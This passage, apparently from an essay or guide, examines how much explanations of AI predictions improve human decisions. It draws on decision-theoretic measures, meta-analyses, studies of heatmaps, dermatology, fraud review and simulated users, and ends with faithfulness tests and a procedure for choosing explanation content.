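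We can separate what an explanation conveys alone from what it helps people find in the case. The independent value, R<sub>Z</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>, is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing only the explanation. The contextual value, R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>Z</sub>, is what they would gain by also seeing the features. The sum of the two, R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>, is the theoretic value. An explanation with a low independent value can still be useful if it directs people to the right part of the case.

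### What real reviewers miss

Suppose reviewers who see the case and the flag, but no explanation, block 25 cases, of which 12 are bad. The 13 good cases they block cost 13 and the 8 bad ones they miss cost 24, for a total of 37. Ideal use of the flag costs 26, so using it better could save at most 11.

Complementary value is R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>A<sup>H</sup></sub>. The second term is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the reviewers' decisions and knows how often they are right. Here this decision-maker would copy the reviewers, because 48% of the cases they block are bad, compared with 11% of those they allow. The payoff is therefore −37, and the complementary value is 11.

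An ideal decision-maker wouldn't always copy the reviewers. If the reviewers had blocked 60 cases, of which 14 were bad, their decisions would have cost 64. Only 23% of the blocked cases would have been bad, so the ideal decision-maker would have allowed everything, at a cost of 60. The extra cost of 4 would have come from reviewers blocking at too low a risk, and telling them the threshold could correct that mistake.

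To measure the behavioural value, the team randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without the explanation. Both groups see the prediction, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. If the cost is 37 without explanations and 34 with them, the behavioural value is 3.

| Value | Formula | Data needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub> | Past cases with known outcomes | 34 |
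| Complementary | R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>A<sup>H</sup></sub> | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation | 11 |
| Behavioural | B − B<sub>¬E</sub> (average payoff with the explanation minus without it) | Decisions and outcomes from both randomly assigned groups | 3 |

The explanation reduced cost by 3 units out of a possible 11, before counting the time people spent reading it. If one unit is $20, it saved $60 over 100 cases, or 60 cents per case. A reviewer paid $30 an hour earns 60 cents in 72 seconds, so the explanation is worth showing only if it adds less than 72 seconds to each review.

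The behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than the baseline. Guo and colleagues regard the second case as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the prior could also have helped them.

Another test of the method used hospital data, with chest X-rays and the biopsy payoffs from the earlier example. A program, rather than doctors, made the biopsy decisions, based on the findings in radiologists' reports. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. The complementary value was also about 0.12, which means the program's decisions captured almost none of the available gain. That result may reflect the program more than it reflects how doctors decide.

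### Two past experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two published experiments to see whether the estimates could account for the results. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. People were poor at this. Their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. All three types of explanation raised accuracy:

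- Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised it by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13).
- Showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11).
- Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

The random highlights contained no information about the model's reasons, so most of the 10-point gain probably had little to do with the content of the explanation. People may have read the reviews more carefully or followed the model more often. If the model was more accurate than they were, following it blindly would have raised their accuracy. Without the random highlights for comparison, the whole gain would have looked like evidence for the explanation method.

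The benchmark in this experiment may also overstate the room left for improvement. According to the published figures, the theoretic value is about 0.5, the maximum for a choice between two options scored by accuracy. Ideal use of the text would then have to identify almost every deceptive review, which seems unlikely for hotel reviews.

The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, asked people whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Some explanations contained useful information. For the book reviews, highlights supporting the model's preferred answer had about half the theoretic value on their own. But people can already tell a good review from a bad one by reading it, and the explanations added almost nothing to their unaided decisions. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method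 would have predicted beforehand that the explanations would fail to help.

That's plausible, but they made this prediction after the results were known. The near-zero quantity was also only the independent part of the complementary value, R<sub>A<sup>H</sup>∪Z</sub> − R<sub>A<sup>H</sup></sub>. By their own account, an explanation can also help by drawing out information from the case, which this part doesn't measure. A low figure is therefore a warning that the explanation may fail, but doesn't prove that it will. It still makes sense to run a small pilot without explanations first to find out what people are missing.

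### When the person and the model share information

The same calculation can help a team choose between models. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate how much an ideal decision-maker who already has a person's decisions would gain from the model's predictions. They also calculate the reverse, how much the person's decisions add to the model's predictions. In data from an earlier deepfake experiment with 5,524 participants, the model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's own decisions about 15%. When people saw the model's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so most of the information they could have gained from the model was missing from their final decisions.

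The paper also tests an explanation built on this idea. The researchers asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses, then revise each guess after seeing a model's prediction. Two of the six features had meaningless names, so people couldn't use them. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the inputs of the six-feature model to keep the two models about equally accurate.

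They then modified SHAP, a common feature-attribution method based on Shapley values, to find which features gave the model information that people lacked. The screen highlighted these features alongside the ordinary SHAP values. With the six-feature model, predictions alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding ordinary SHAP values did not improve on this (5.88 points), but adding both the SHAP values and the highlights increased the reduction to 6.94 points.

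The highlights did less well with the four-feature model, reducing error by 5.31 points compared with 5.96 across all three conditions. If the groups were of similar size, the other two averaged about 6.3, so highlighting may have done harm where the model had little to add. The researchers hid the meaning of two features to create a gap in people's knowledge, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. A team would need to find such a gap in its own work before copying the method.

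When a person and a model rely on some of the same evidence, the overlap can limit the gain from seeing the model's output or even make the person's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benefit of seeing the output equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. People with correlation neglect treat the two sources as independent and count the shared evidence twice, so the penalty can be larger than the value of the new information.

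One of their examples shows why independence matters. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One positive judgement raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent ones raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the model looked at the same X-ray and made the same mistake, their positive judgements would be much weaker evidence, but a doctor who ignored the overlap would still be confident.

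In their mathematical analysis, the key quantity is λ, the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. Even a weak model helps if λ is below one half. Above that, the model helps only when its precision (a measure of how informative it is) exceeds (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1), where τ<sub>0</sub> is the precision of the prior and τ<sub>H</sub> that of the person's information. If both equal 1 and 60% of the model's evidence is shared, the threshold is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so a model less than 40% as informative as the person makes decisions worse.

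These results are theoretical and assume normally distributed evidence and squared errors, so the one-half cutoff can't be applied directly to a fraud queue. But the overlap there is probably high, since analysts and the model look at much of the same data. An explanation that separated the model's new evidence from what the analyst had already considered might reduce double-counting. Amin and colleagues suggest this kind of design but don't test it. Conversely, Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if the model's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, the person can use strategies that guarantee an improvement.

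### Simulated users

A team with a dozen possible explanations can rarely test them all on people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose training a machine-learning model on exactly what a participant would see, then checking how often it answers new cases correctly. They call this a SimEval. Unlike the ideal decision-maker, the trained model has seen only a limited number of examples, so an explanation can help it.

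In one test by Chen and colleagues, users had to predict whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. After 1,000 training examples, the simulated user was right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP and 60.3% with no explanation. People recruited online, 20 per condition, scored 69.4%, 41.4% and 48.6%. LIME helped most in both cases, but the simulation greatly overstated how well people would do with it. The simulated user also did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The researchers advise paying attention only to large differences.

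Martin and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation on the fraud-review experiment. The simulated user was a random forest, a standard prediction method, trained on 1,000 transactions and tested on 500. None of the explanations gave it a statistically significant advantage over the model's score alone, which matches the result for the analysts. This match is only mild support for the method, because a small experiment can easily miss a difference. The estimates for TreeInterpreter and the score alone were also in the opposite order. PDR, a cost measure where lower is better, was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter and 9.7% with the score alone for the simulated user, but 10.0% and 9.2% for the analysts. The simulation predicted analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud model's own score did.

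The simulation is more useful as a rough estimate of how much the analysts could have improved. Its PDR ranged from 7.1% to 10.3% across the four conditions, and the analysts' ranged from 9.2% to 11.6%. A program that could use every field on the screen did only slightly better than the analysts, so perhaps no explanation of this model could have helped them much. A stronger program trained on more transactions might show that more improvement was possible.

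A newer approach uses language models in place of human participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran versions of five published studies on 14 language models that can read images, then compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In the study of reliance on advice, the average was 0.67 and all 14 models had positive correlations.

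That result is weaker than it sounds. The reliance study had only three conditions, and three of their six possible orders would give a positive correlation by chance. The 14 models also probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement doesn't amount to 14 independent confirmations. A second version of the study, on classifying biographies, failed because the models were already so accurate that advice could hardly help them. In a study of improving a classifier, two of the Claude models ranked the explanations in roughly the opposite order from people.

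Kenny and colleagues compare a language model to a badly calibrated thermometer, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if its errors are similar in both. More precisely, the model ranks two conditions correctly if its errors in them differ by less than people's true results do. A designer can't check this without human data, but it is more likely to hold for very different explanations than for two versions of the same one.

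A simulated user's errors may also depend on which version of a system it sees. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that two simulated users with the same description can start to behave like different people when they see different versions. If one gives a higher rating, its version may be better, or that simulated user may have become easier to please. Specifying more of the user's characteristics at the start reduces the problem. For now, simulated users seem good enough to rule out the worst candidates on a long list, but not to choose between the final two.

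### Does an explanation have to let people check the advice?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful in a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Suppose a program reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Checking this without help means solving the maze, but if the program draws the route, anyone can follow it and see whether it works. By contrast, an explanation of a prediction about reoffending may show that age and past arrests mattered, but the person still won't know whether the prediction is right.

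Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people with explanations didn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only recommendations and confidence scores. In the remaining five tasks, which included mazes and trivia questions, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments when the results were already available.

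Guo and colleagues reject the theory. They argue that verifiability matters only when an explanation directly reveals the true state, and that an explanation can also help through its relationship to the features and the prediction. The 100 cases can illustrate this. Suppose the explanation shows that 12 of the 30 flags were due only to a new device, and that experienced reviewers know such flags are usually false alarms. Only 1 of the 12 cases is bad, compared with 15 of the other 18. Reviewers who allow the 12 and block the 18 reduce the total cost from 26 to 18. They can't verify any single recommendation, but they make better decisions. (The result about redundancy still holds. An ideal decision-maker who saw the device field would already have reached 18.)

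The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fok and Weld ask when a person with an AI will outperform either one alone, while Guo and colleagues ask when an explanation will improve decisions at all. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy, but Fok and Weld list it as a failure to beat the AI, so the result fits both accounts.

Fok and Weld also describe verification as a matter of degree, and they expect that drawing 90% of a route through a maze would help because it makes checking easier. Learning that a flag is probably a false alarm might then count as partial verification, which would make the disagreement much smaller. But the theory would also become hard to refute, since any explanation that helped could count as having allowed some checking.

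Verifiability is probably too strict as an absolute rule, but it is a good guide to where large gains are likely. Designers should use checkable evidence wherever it exists, such as a link to the paragraph that answers a question. For predictions about fraud, credit or reoffending, which nobody can fully check in time, they should expect smaller gains and measure the complementary value first.

### What can make the estimates wrong

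The benchmark is a ceiling only if it includes everything reviewers know. They may have private information, such as something a customer told them. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for this by adding reviewers' decisions to the recorded features and checking whether an ideal decision-maker would do better with the decisions than without them.

In the 100-case example, suppose the reviewers had blocked 6 unflagged cases, and 3 of them were bad. That is 50%, compared with 6% of all unflagged cases, so the reviewers must know something that the flag doesn't show. An ideal decision-maker who had both the flag and the reviewers' decisions would block those 6 cases as well as the 30 flagged ones. The loss would be 17 for the good cases blocked and 3 for the one bad case missed, or 20 in total. The room for improvement would then be 17, but a team that ignored the reviewers' private information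 would estimate it at 11.

With images and text, each case is unique, so a program could memorise the outcome for every chest X-ray, for example, and appear to make perfect decisions. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases together. They choose the grouping with the best payoff, provided that it performs at most slightly better on the cases used to build it than on other cases. The resulting benchmark is guaranteed to be an upper limit on human performance only if the people in the experiment also see the grouped information. Few hospitals would show doctors a blurred composite of several X-rays, so in practice the benchmark is an estimate that a good doctor might beat. Guo, Wu and colleagues train a predictive model instead, which is easier, but a better model could always show that more improvement is possible.

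Calculating all three values also requires the true state of each case. Because of selective labels, the merchant's fraud records lack this for most declined orders. The merchant could instead have senior analysts fully investigate a random sample from the queue. At ten minutes per order, 500 orders would take about 83 hours, and the labels would still contain any mistakes the analysts made.

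## Choosing what the explanation says

Once a team knows how much room there is for improvement, it has to decide what explanation to show, if any. It could list the features behind the score, show similar past cases, or write a paragraph of reasons. Experiments suggest that most explanations help little beyond the advice itself. A few have helped a lot, and some have mainly made people follow the model more often.

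### The pooled evidence

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments to compare people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse, with an effect of −0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), and adding explanations made no significant difference. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from one person to the next, this is a loss of about 2 points.

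Combining people with AI tended to improve performance where people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen it where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are worse than a model at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and it doesn't isolate the explanation's effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. It compared advice that comes with an explanation both to no support and to advice alone.

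| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation vs no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice and explanation vs advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
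| – similar or typical examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

So most of the benefit comes from the advice. With the same 10-point spread in accuracy, the explanation adds less than one percentage point. Even that may be an overestimate, because the gains were largest in studies with faults such as unclear random assignment or participants excluded after the fact. When Haag left out the four high-risk studies, the effect fell to 0.07 and the interval included zero.

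Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation and concluded that type doesn't systematically affect performance. It seems right that a designer can't tell from this table which type is best. But the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a useful gain or real harm, so the data don't show that the types are equally good.

The exceptions are more informative than the average. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and without them the effects were small and fairly consistent. Haag suggests that results depend on cognitive fit, meaning how well the form of the information suits the mental work the task requires. A list of features might help with a quick diagnosis but hinder planning. This account is plausible but easy to apply after the fact, so it helps to look at experiments that show what people did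 with the content.

### When the content mattered

The best result for explanations comes from a Siemens factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to inspect 200 images of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product and the model's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the model located a possible defect.

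The heatmap raised balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on defective and faultless products, from 88.6% to 96.3%. The model alone reached 95.6%, so workers who saw only the score did worse than the model, and workers who saw the heatmap did slightly better. Workers with the heatmap also overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without it, and both groups took about five seconds per image.

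Workers overruled more of the model's wrong predictions when they had the heatmap. If the heatmap had merely made them trust the model, they would have overruled fewer. It probably helped because workers could check the marked spot against the reference picture to see whether a component was missing, rather than having to search for the defect. Fok and Weld's verifiability theory predicts a large gain in cases like this.

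The same team ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but for a different reason. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) and overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). A marked region on an X-ray is harder to judge than a missing component, and the heatmap seems to have worked partly by making the radiologists more willing to agree with the predictions. If a missed lesion does far more harm than a false alarm, the gain is worth less than the accuracy figure suggests.

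*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays. One gave only the model's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a heatmap, a set of similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a paragraph written by the language model GPT-4V. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the results below come from the preprint. They cover 623 members of the public, who judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the model was right about 10 of them.

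| Display | Change in accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order is the same in every column. The more a display helped when the model was right, the more it hurt when the model was wrong. We'd expect this if the displays differed in how strongly they pushed people to follow the model but hardly differed in how well they helped people tell good advice from bad. The overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant.

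Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons add 4.8 points when the model is right and subtract 6.5 when it is wrong. They therefore help on balance if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. This rough estimate assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that people would react the same way to a worse model. If the model's errors were mostly missed melanomas, the required accuracy would probably be higher.

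The public was also poor at judging the reasons. When the model was right, written reasons helped more than heatmaps, even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality. In one case, the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation was that the two halves didn't match. This described the picture fairly but was a poor reason for the diagnosis.

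In the second half of the study, 153 primary care doctors typed in their own diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, the prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points and written reasons raised it by 17.7, but the interval for the difference ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with written reasons. This is a reason not to assume that doctors want written reasons, but it doesn't prove that written reasons do harm.

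Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions barely reduced the doctors' accuracy. They attribute this to expertise, arguing that doctors use an explanation to test a hypothesis they already have, whereas lay people use it to form one. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. Lay people started at about 70%. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that medical students, who did the same task as the doctors, relied on the model more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

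Experience didn't protect people in a third setting. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to advance or reject the idea, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendation, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw the recommendation alone.

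Accounts differ on whether the rationale group did better than unaided people. In the 2025 conference version, both AI groups did better, while Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no benefit. According to Wright, evaluators with rationales were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so turned down more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced. The panel's view is only a proxy for whether an idea would have succeeded, though it was presumably the standard the organisers cared about.

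The factory worker could test the heatmap against the product in a few seconds. An evaluator testing a rationale for rejecting an innovation would have to reread the application and think it through again, which is the work the rationale seemed to save. I expect most written reasons for hard judgements to have this problem.

### What speaks for each option

**Feature attributions** are easy to produce for almost any model with existing software. They are useful when the person can quickly look up the named feature in the case, as an analyst can with a shipping address. But they show only what the model used, not whether it was right to use it. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task. Those extra overrides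 were no more accurate. People reasonably suspected bias, but they couldn't tell from the list of features which recommendations the bias had made wrong.

The terms an explanation uses can matter as much as the method that generates it. In the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning improved diagnosis.

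**Similar past cases** can give the decision-maker information about the outcome, which attributions do not. Suppose the fraud analyst sees the 20 most similar past orders, and 6 of them were fraudulent. That suggests a 30% risk, which is above the 21% threshold at which declining pays. Twenty cases are a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but they still give the analyst some evidence about whether to decline.

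Showing past cases only works if the program picks them by similarity, regardless of how they turned out. In the dermatology study, every retrieved image had the same label as the model's prediction. Such a display looks equally supportive whether the prediction is right or wrong, which may be why it increased deference. The past cases also need reliable outcomes, which most declined orders lack.

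**Counterfactuals** suit people who can change the input. A rejected loan applicant can act on knowing what income would have been enough, and a doctor can compare a patient's predicted risk under two treatment plans. A fraud analyst can't change the order, so learning that it would have passed with a different browser is mostly a distraction. Haag makes the related point that hypothetical alternatives may support exploration and learning but aren't needed for rapid classification.

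**Evidence for and against each option** is the most ambitious alternative because it removes the recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this evaluative AI. The person picks a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that ordinary explanations don't help people consider options other than the one the machine recommends. This is true even of designs that delay the recommendation to make people think, since the explanation still concerns only the machine's choice.

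One way to measure such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a fact appears when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

LR = P(*e* | fraud) ÷ P(*e* | genuine)

The logarithm of this ratio is called the weight of evidence. Positive weights count for the hypothesis and negative ones against it. For example, suppose an order goes to an address the customer has never used, which happens in 60% of frauds and 20% of genuine orders, so the ratio is 3. The account is also several years old, which is true of 10% of frauds and 40% of genuine orders, so the ratio for account age is 0.25.

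The analyst starts from 15% fraud, or odds of 15 to 85. With only the new address, the odds triple and the probability of fraud rises to about 35%, so the analyst should decline. With both facts, it falls to about 12%, and the analyst should approve. A display that listed only the evidence for the model's suspicion would have led to the wrong action. (Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two facts are independent within each group, and features of a real order often aren't.)

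Some evidence suggests that the approach works. In behavioural experiments, people decided more accurately and relied less on the model with a version based on the weight of evidence than with a recommendation and an explanation, though they ignored slightly more good advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a related result from fact-checking, in which showing people reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false reduced their over-reliance on a language model's wrong answers.

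The paper itself proposes a compromise that keeps the recommendation but explains why the model ranks it above the answer the person would probably have given, to address the person's likely misconception. The system has to predict that answer, and the explanation is less useful when the prediction is wrong.

I think showing evidence on both sides is the best default for a hard judgement when there are two or three options and the person has time to read. It works less well when the model is much more accurate than the person, because it withholds the model's recommendation, which is then the most useful information available. If a language model writes both sides, it can also produce an equally fluent case for each, and a reader may wrongly conclude that a one-sided decision is close.

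**Explanations of uncertainty** start with a probability, which the decision-maker can compare with the threshold. If an analyst knows that declining is the better choice when the risk of fraud is above 21%, "30% risk of fraud" may be all they need, provided the number is accurate in the cases where people would use it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. The human players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI suggestions with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

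When the people and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers did about as well as chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A confidence score can be reliable overall and still fail in the disagreements, which are the only cases where it could change what anyone does. A team should therefore measure the score's accuracy on disagreements separately.

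A person also can't tell from a probability alone what to do about the doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from. For example, if two documents contradict each other, a reader who knows which two can compare their dates, but "60% confident" doesn't identify the documents.

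**Direct access to the evidence** means a link to the paragraph, record or image region that bears on the question. In the trivia tournament, people abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. Each agent's builders designed its explanations, so this was not a controlled comparison, and the agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways. Gor and colleagues also found that the mere presence of quotations swayed people, although it did not predict whether the AI was right. A quotation is only useful if people can check that it's genuine and relevant, so it should link to its place in the original.

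A link also lets the reader judge the paragraph on its merits, without having to know whether the model relied on it.

### Checking faithfulness before use

The other options depend, to varying degrees, on the explanation's faithfulness. Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether the explanation makes sense to a reader) and utility (whether it helps the reader achieve a goal). Asking users what they think of an explanation mostly measures plausibility. Developers have to test faithfulness on the model itself, and they can do most of that testing before any user sees the system.

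**Model randomisation**, the simplest test, involves replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers, or retraining it on shuffled labels, and then producing the explanations again. The new model has learned nothing useful, so its explanations should look very different. If they look the same, they can't depend on what the original model learned. Some heatmap methods fail because they mostly trace the edges of objects in the image, which don't depend on the model. The test is easy to pass, though, since a program that highlighted pixels at random would pass it.

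**Perturbation** tests whether the features in the explanation actually affect the output. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for a case, *T* the features that the explanation lists, and *x*<sub>−T</sub> the same case with neutral values in place of those features. Let *x*<sub>T</sub> be the case with only the listed features intact. Two quantities are then useful:

- Comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*<sub>−T</sub>), which should be large
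- Sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*<sub>T</sub>), which should be close to zero

Suppose an order scores 560. Neutralising the six listed features lowers the score to 420, while neutralising six features picked at random lowers it to 545 on average. The listed features therefore matter much more than most. If the developer neutralises everything except those six and the score is still 535, the six also account for most of the score. Neutralising features that lower the score would raise it instead, so a developer should test them separately.

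In this test, changing features one by one can create impossible cases, such as a French postcode in Texas, and the model may be reacting to the impossible combination rather than to the changed feature. Taking the replacement values from real, similar cases reduces the problem. Features can also matter only in combination. For example, a mismatch between the billing and shipping addresses may be suspicious even when neither address is suspicious on its own. Sun describes methods that address this by assigning importance to pairs or groups of inputs. Some attribution methods compute their scores by perturbing the input, so a developer should avoid testing them with the same perturbation.

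**Disagreement between methods** is a warning sign that is easy to check for. A team can run two or three attribution programs on a few hundred cases and count how many of the top six features they share, and whether they agree on the direction of each. The programs define importance in slightly different ways, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is broken. But if one program's list would lead an analyst to check the shipping address and another's would lead them to check the browser, the choice of program determines what the analyst does, and the team needs a reason for that choice. The perturbation results can provide one. The team can also run a program that samples at random, such as LIME, twice on the same cases to see whether its results change.

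Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar methods can share a mistake.

**Stated reasons** from a language model need different tests, since the text may be a good argument for the answer and still have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Three checks are practical for most teams:

- *Add a cue.* Insert something that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a senior colleague thinks the order is genuine. Among the cases where the verdict changes, count how often the stated reasons mention the note. Rerun some cases without the note as well, because verdicts can change by chance.
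- *Change a cited fact.* If the model says it declined an order because the account is two days old, make the account two years old. If the verdict stays the same in most such cases, the stated reason was probably not decisive. (In a single case, other facts might have been enough to justify it.)
- *Edit the reasoning.* Some models write out steps before they answer. Reverse one of the steps, let the model continue, and see whether the answer follows. If it never does, the steps were probably not producing the answer.

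These checks only catch influences that somebody thought to test. Researchers are still working out how far to trust the measures, and Sun includes a framework for evaluating existing tests of written reasoning. A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one.

Sometimes it's clear without running the checks that an explanation doesn't reflect how the model made its prediction. In the dermatology study, one model made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. Those reasons describe why someone might make that diagnosis, but they have no particular connection to the first model's computation, and the interface should label them accordingly.

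### When faithfulness matters

Whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on what the person will do with it. It does whenever their next step relies on a belief about the model. A developer who removes a feature because it appeared in the explanation wastes the effort if the model never used it. An analyst who discounts a score because it seems to depend on an outdated address is making a mistake if it doesn't. A customer whose order was refused is owed the actual reason.

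An explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less when the person can judge the content independently. A factory worker can look where a heatmap points and see whether a component is missing, so the heatmap is still useful if it marks the right place for the wrong reason. Links to source documents and past cases with outcomes are similar, though they must be accurate about the world, which is a separate requirement and no easier to meet.

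Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to help. It may describe a model trained on the wrong label, as with the patient whose few past visits led to a low score for medical need. It may be correct but too long to read in a minute. Most often, I suspect, it's correct and readable but gives the person no reason to act differently. So I'd treat faithfulness as a test that some explanations must pass before people see them, rather than a score to maximise.

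### Matching the content to an action

A team can use the following procedure to choose the content. The examples come from the fraud queue.

1. **Name the mistake and the action that would correct it.** "Analysts don't understand the score" is too vague. "Analysts approve orders with a 30% risk of fraud, and should decline them" is specific enough.

2. **Find out what the analyst was missing.** The complementary value gives the size of the gap. To find the cause, sit with a few analysts while they go through cases they got wrong.

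3. **Pick the content that supplies the missing thing.** The table gives starting points.

| What the decision-maker lacks | Content to try first | What they might then do |
|---|---|---|
| The level of risk | A tested probability beside the decision threshold | Decline an order at 30% |
| Where to look | A short list of features, or a marked region | Check past deliveries to the address |
| Experience of such cases | The nearest past cases, whatever their outcomes | Approve a type of order that is usually genuine |
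| A reason to question a first impression | Evidence for and against each action | Escalate instead of declining |
| The source of a claim | A link to the record or paragraph | Reject a summary that misquotes it |
| The effect of a different choice | Predictions under each available choice | Pick another treatment plan |

4. **Complete this sentence:** "When the analyst sees ___, they will ___ instead of ___, because ___." If nobody on the team can fill in the blanks for a real past order, the explanation has no purpose yet.

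5. **See whether the content differs when the model is wrong.** Take 20 past orders that the model scored correctly and 20 that it scored badly, hide the outcomes, and ask experienced analysts to use the explanations to sort them. If they do no better than they would with the score alone, the explanation will probably affect how often people follow the model without helping them choose when. Forty orders are enough to expose a useless explanation, but not to compare two decent ones.

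6. **Run the faithfulness checks if the sentence in step 4 depends on how the model works.** For "the analyst will ignore the score because it relies on an outdated address", they're essential. For "the analyst will open the delivery record", the team should spend the time making sure that the link goes to the right record.

7. **Keep the version without an explanation as a candidate.** The pooled results make it a strong one, and it costs the analyst no reading time. If two explanations look equally promising, try the one the analyst can check faster.

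## Placing the explanation in the workflow

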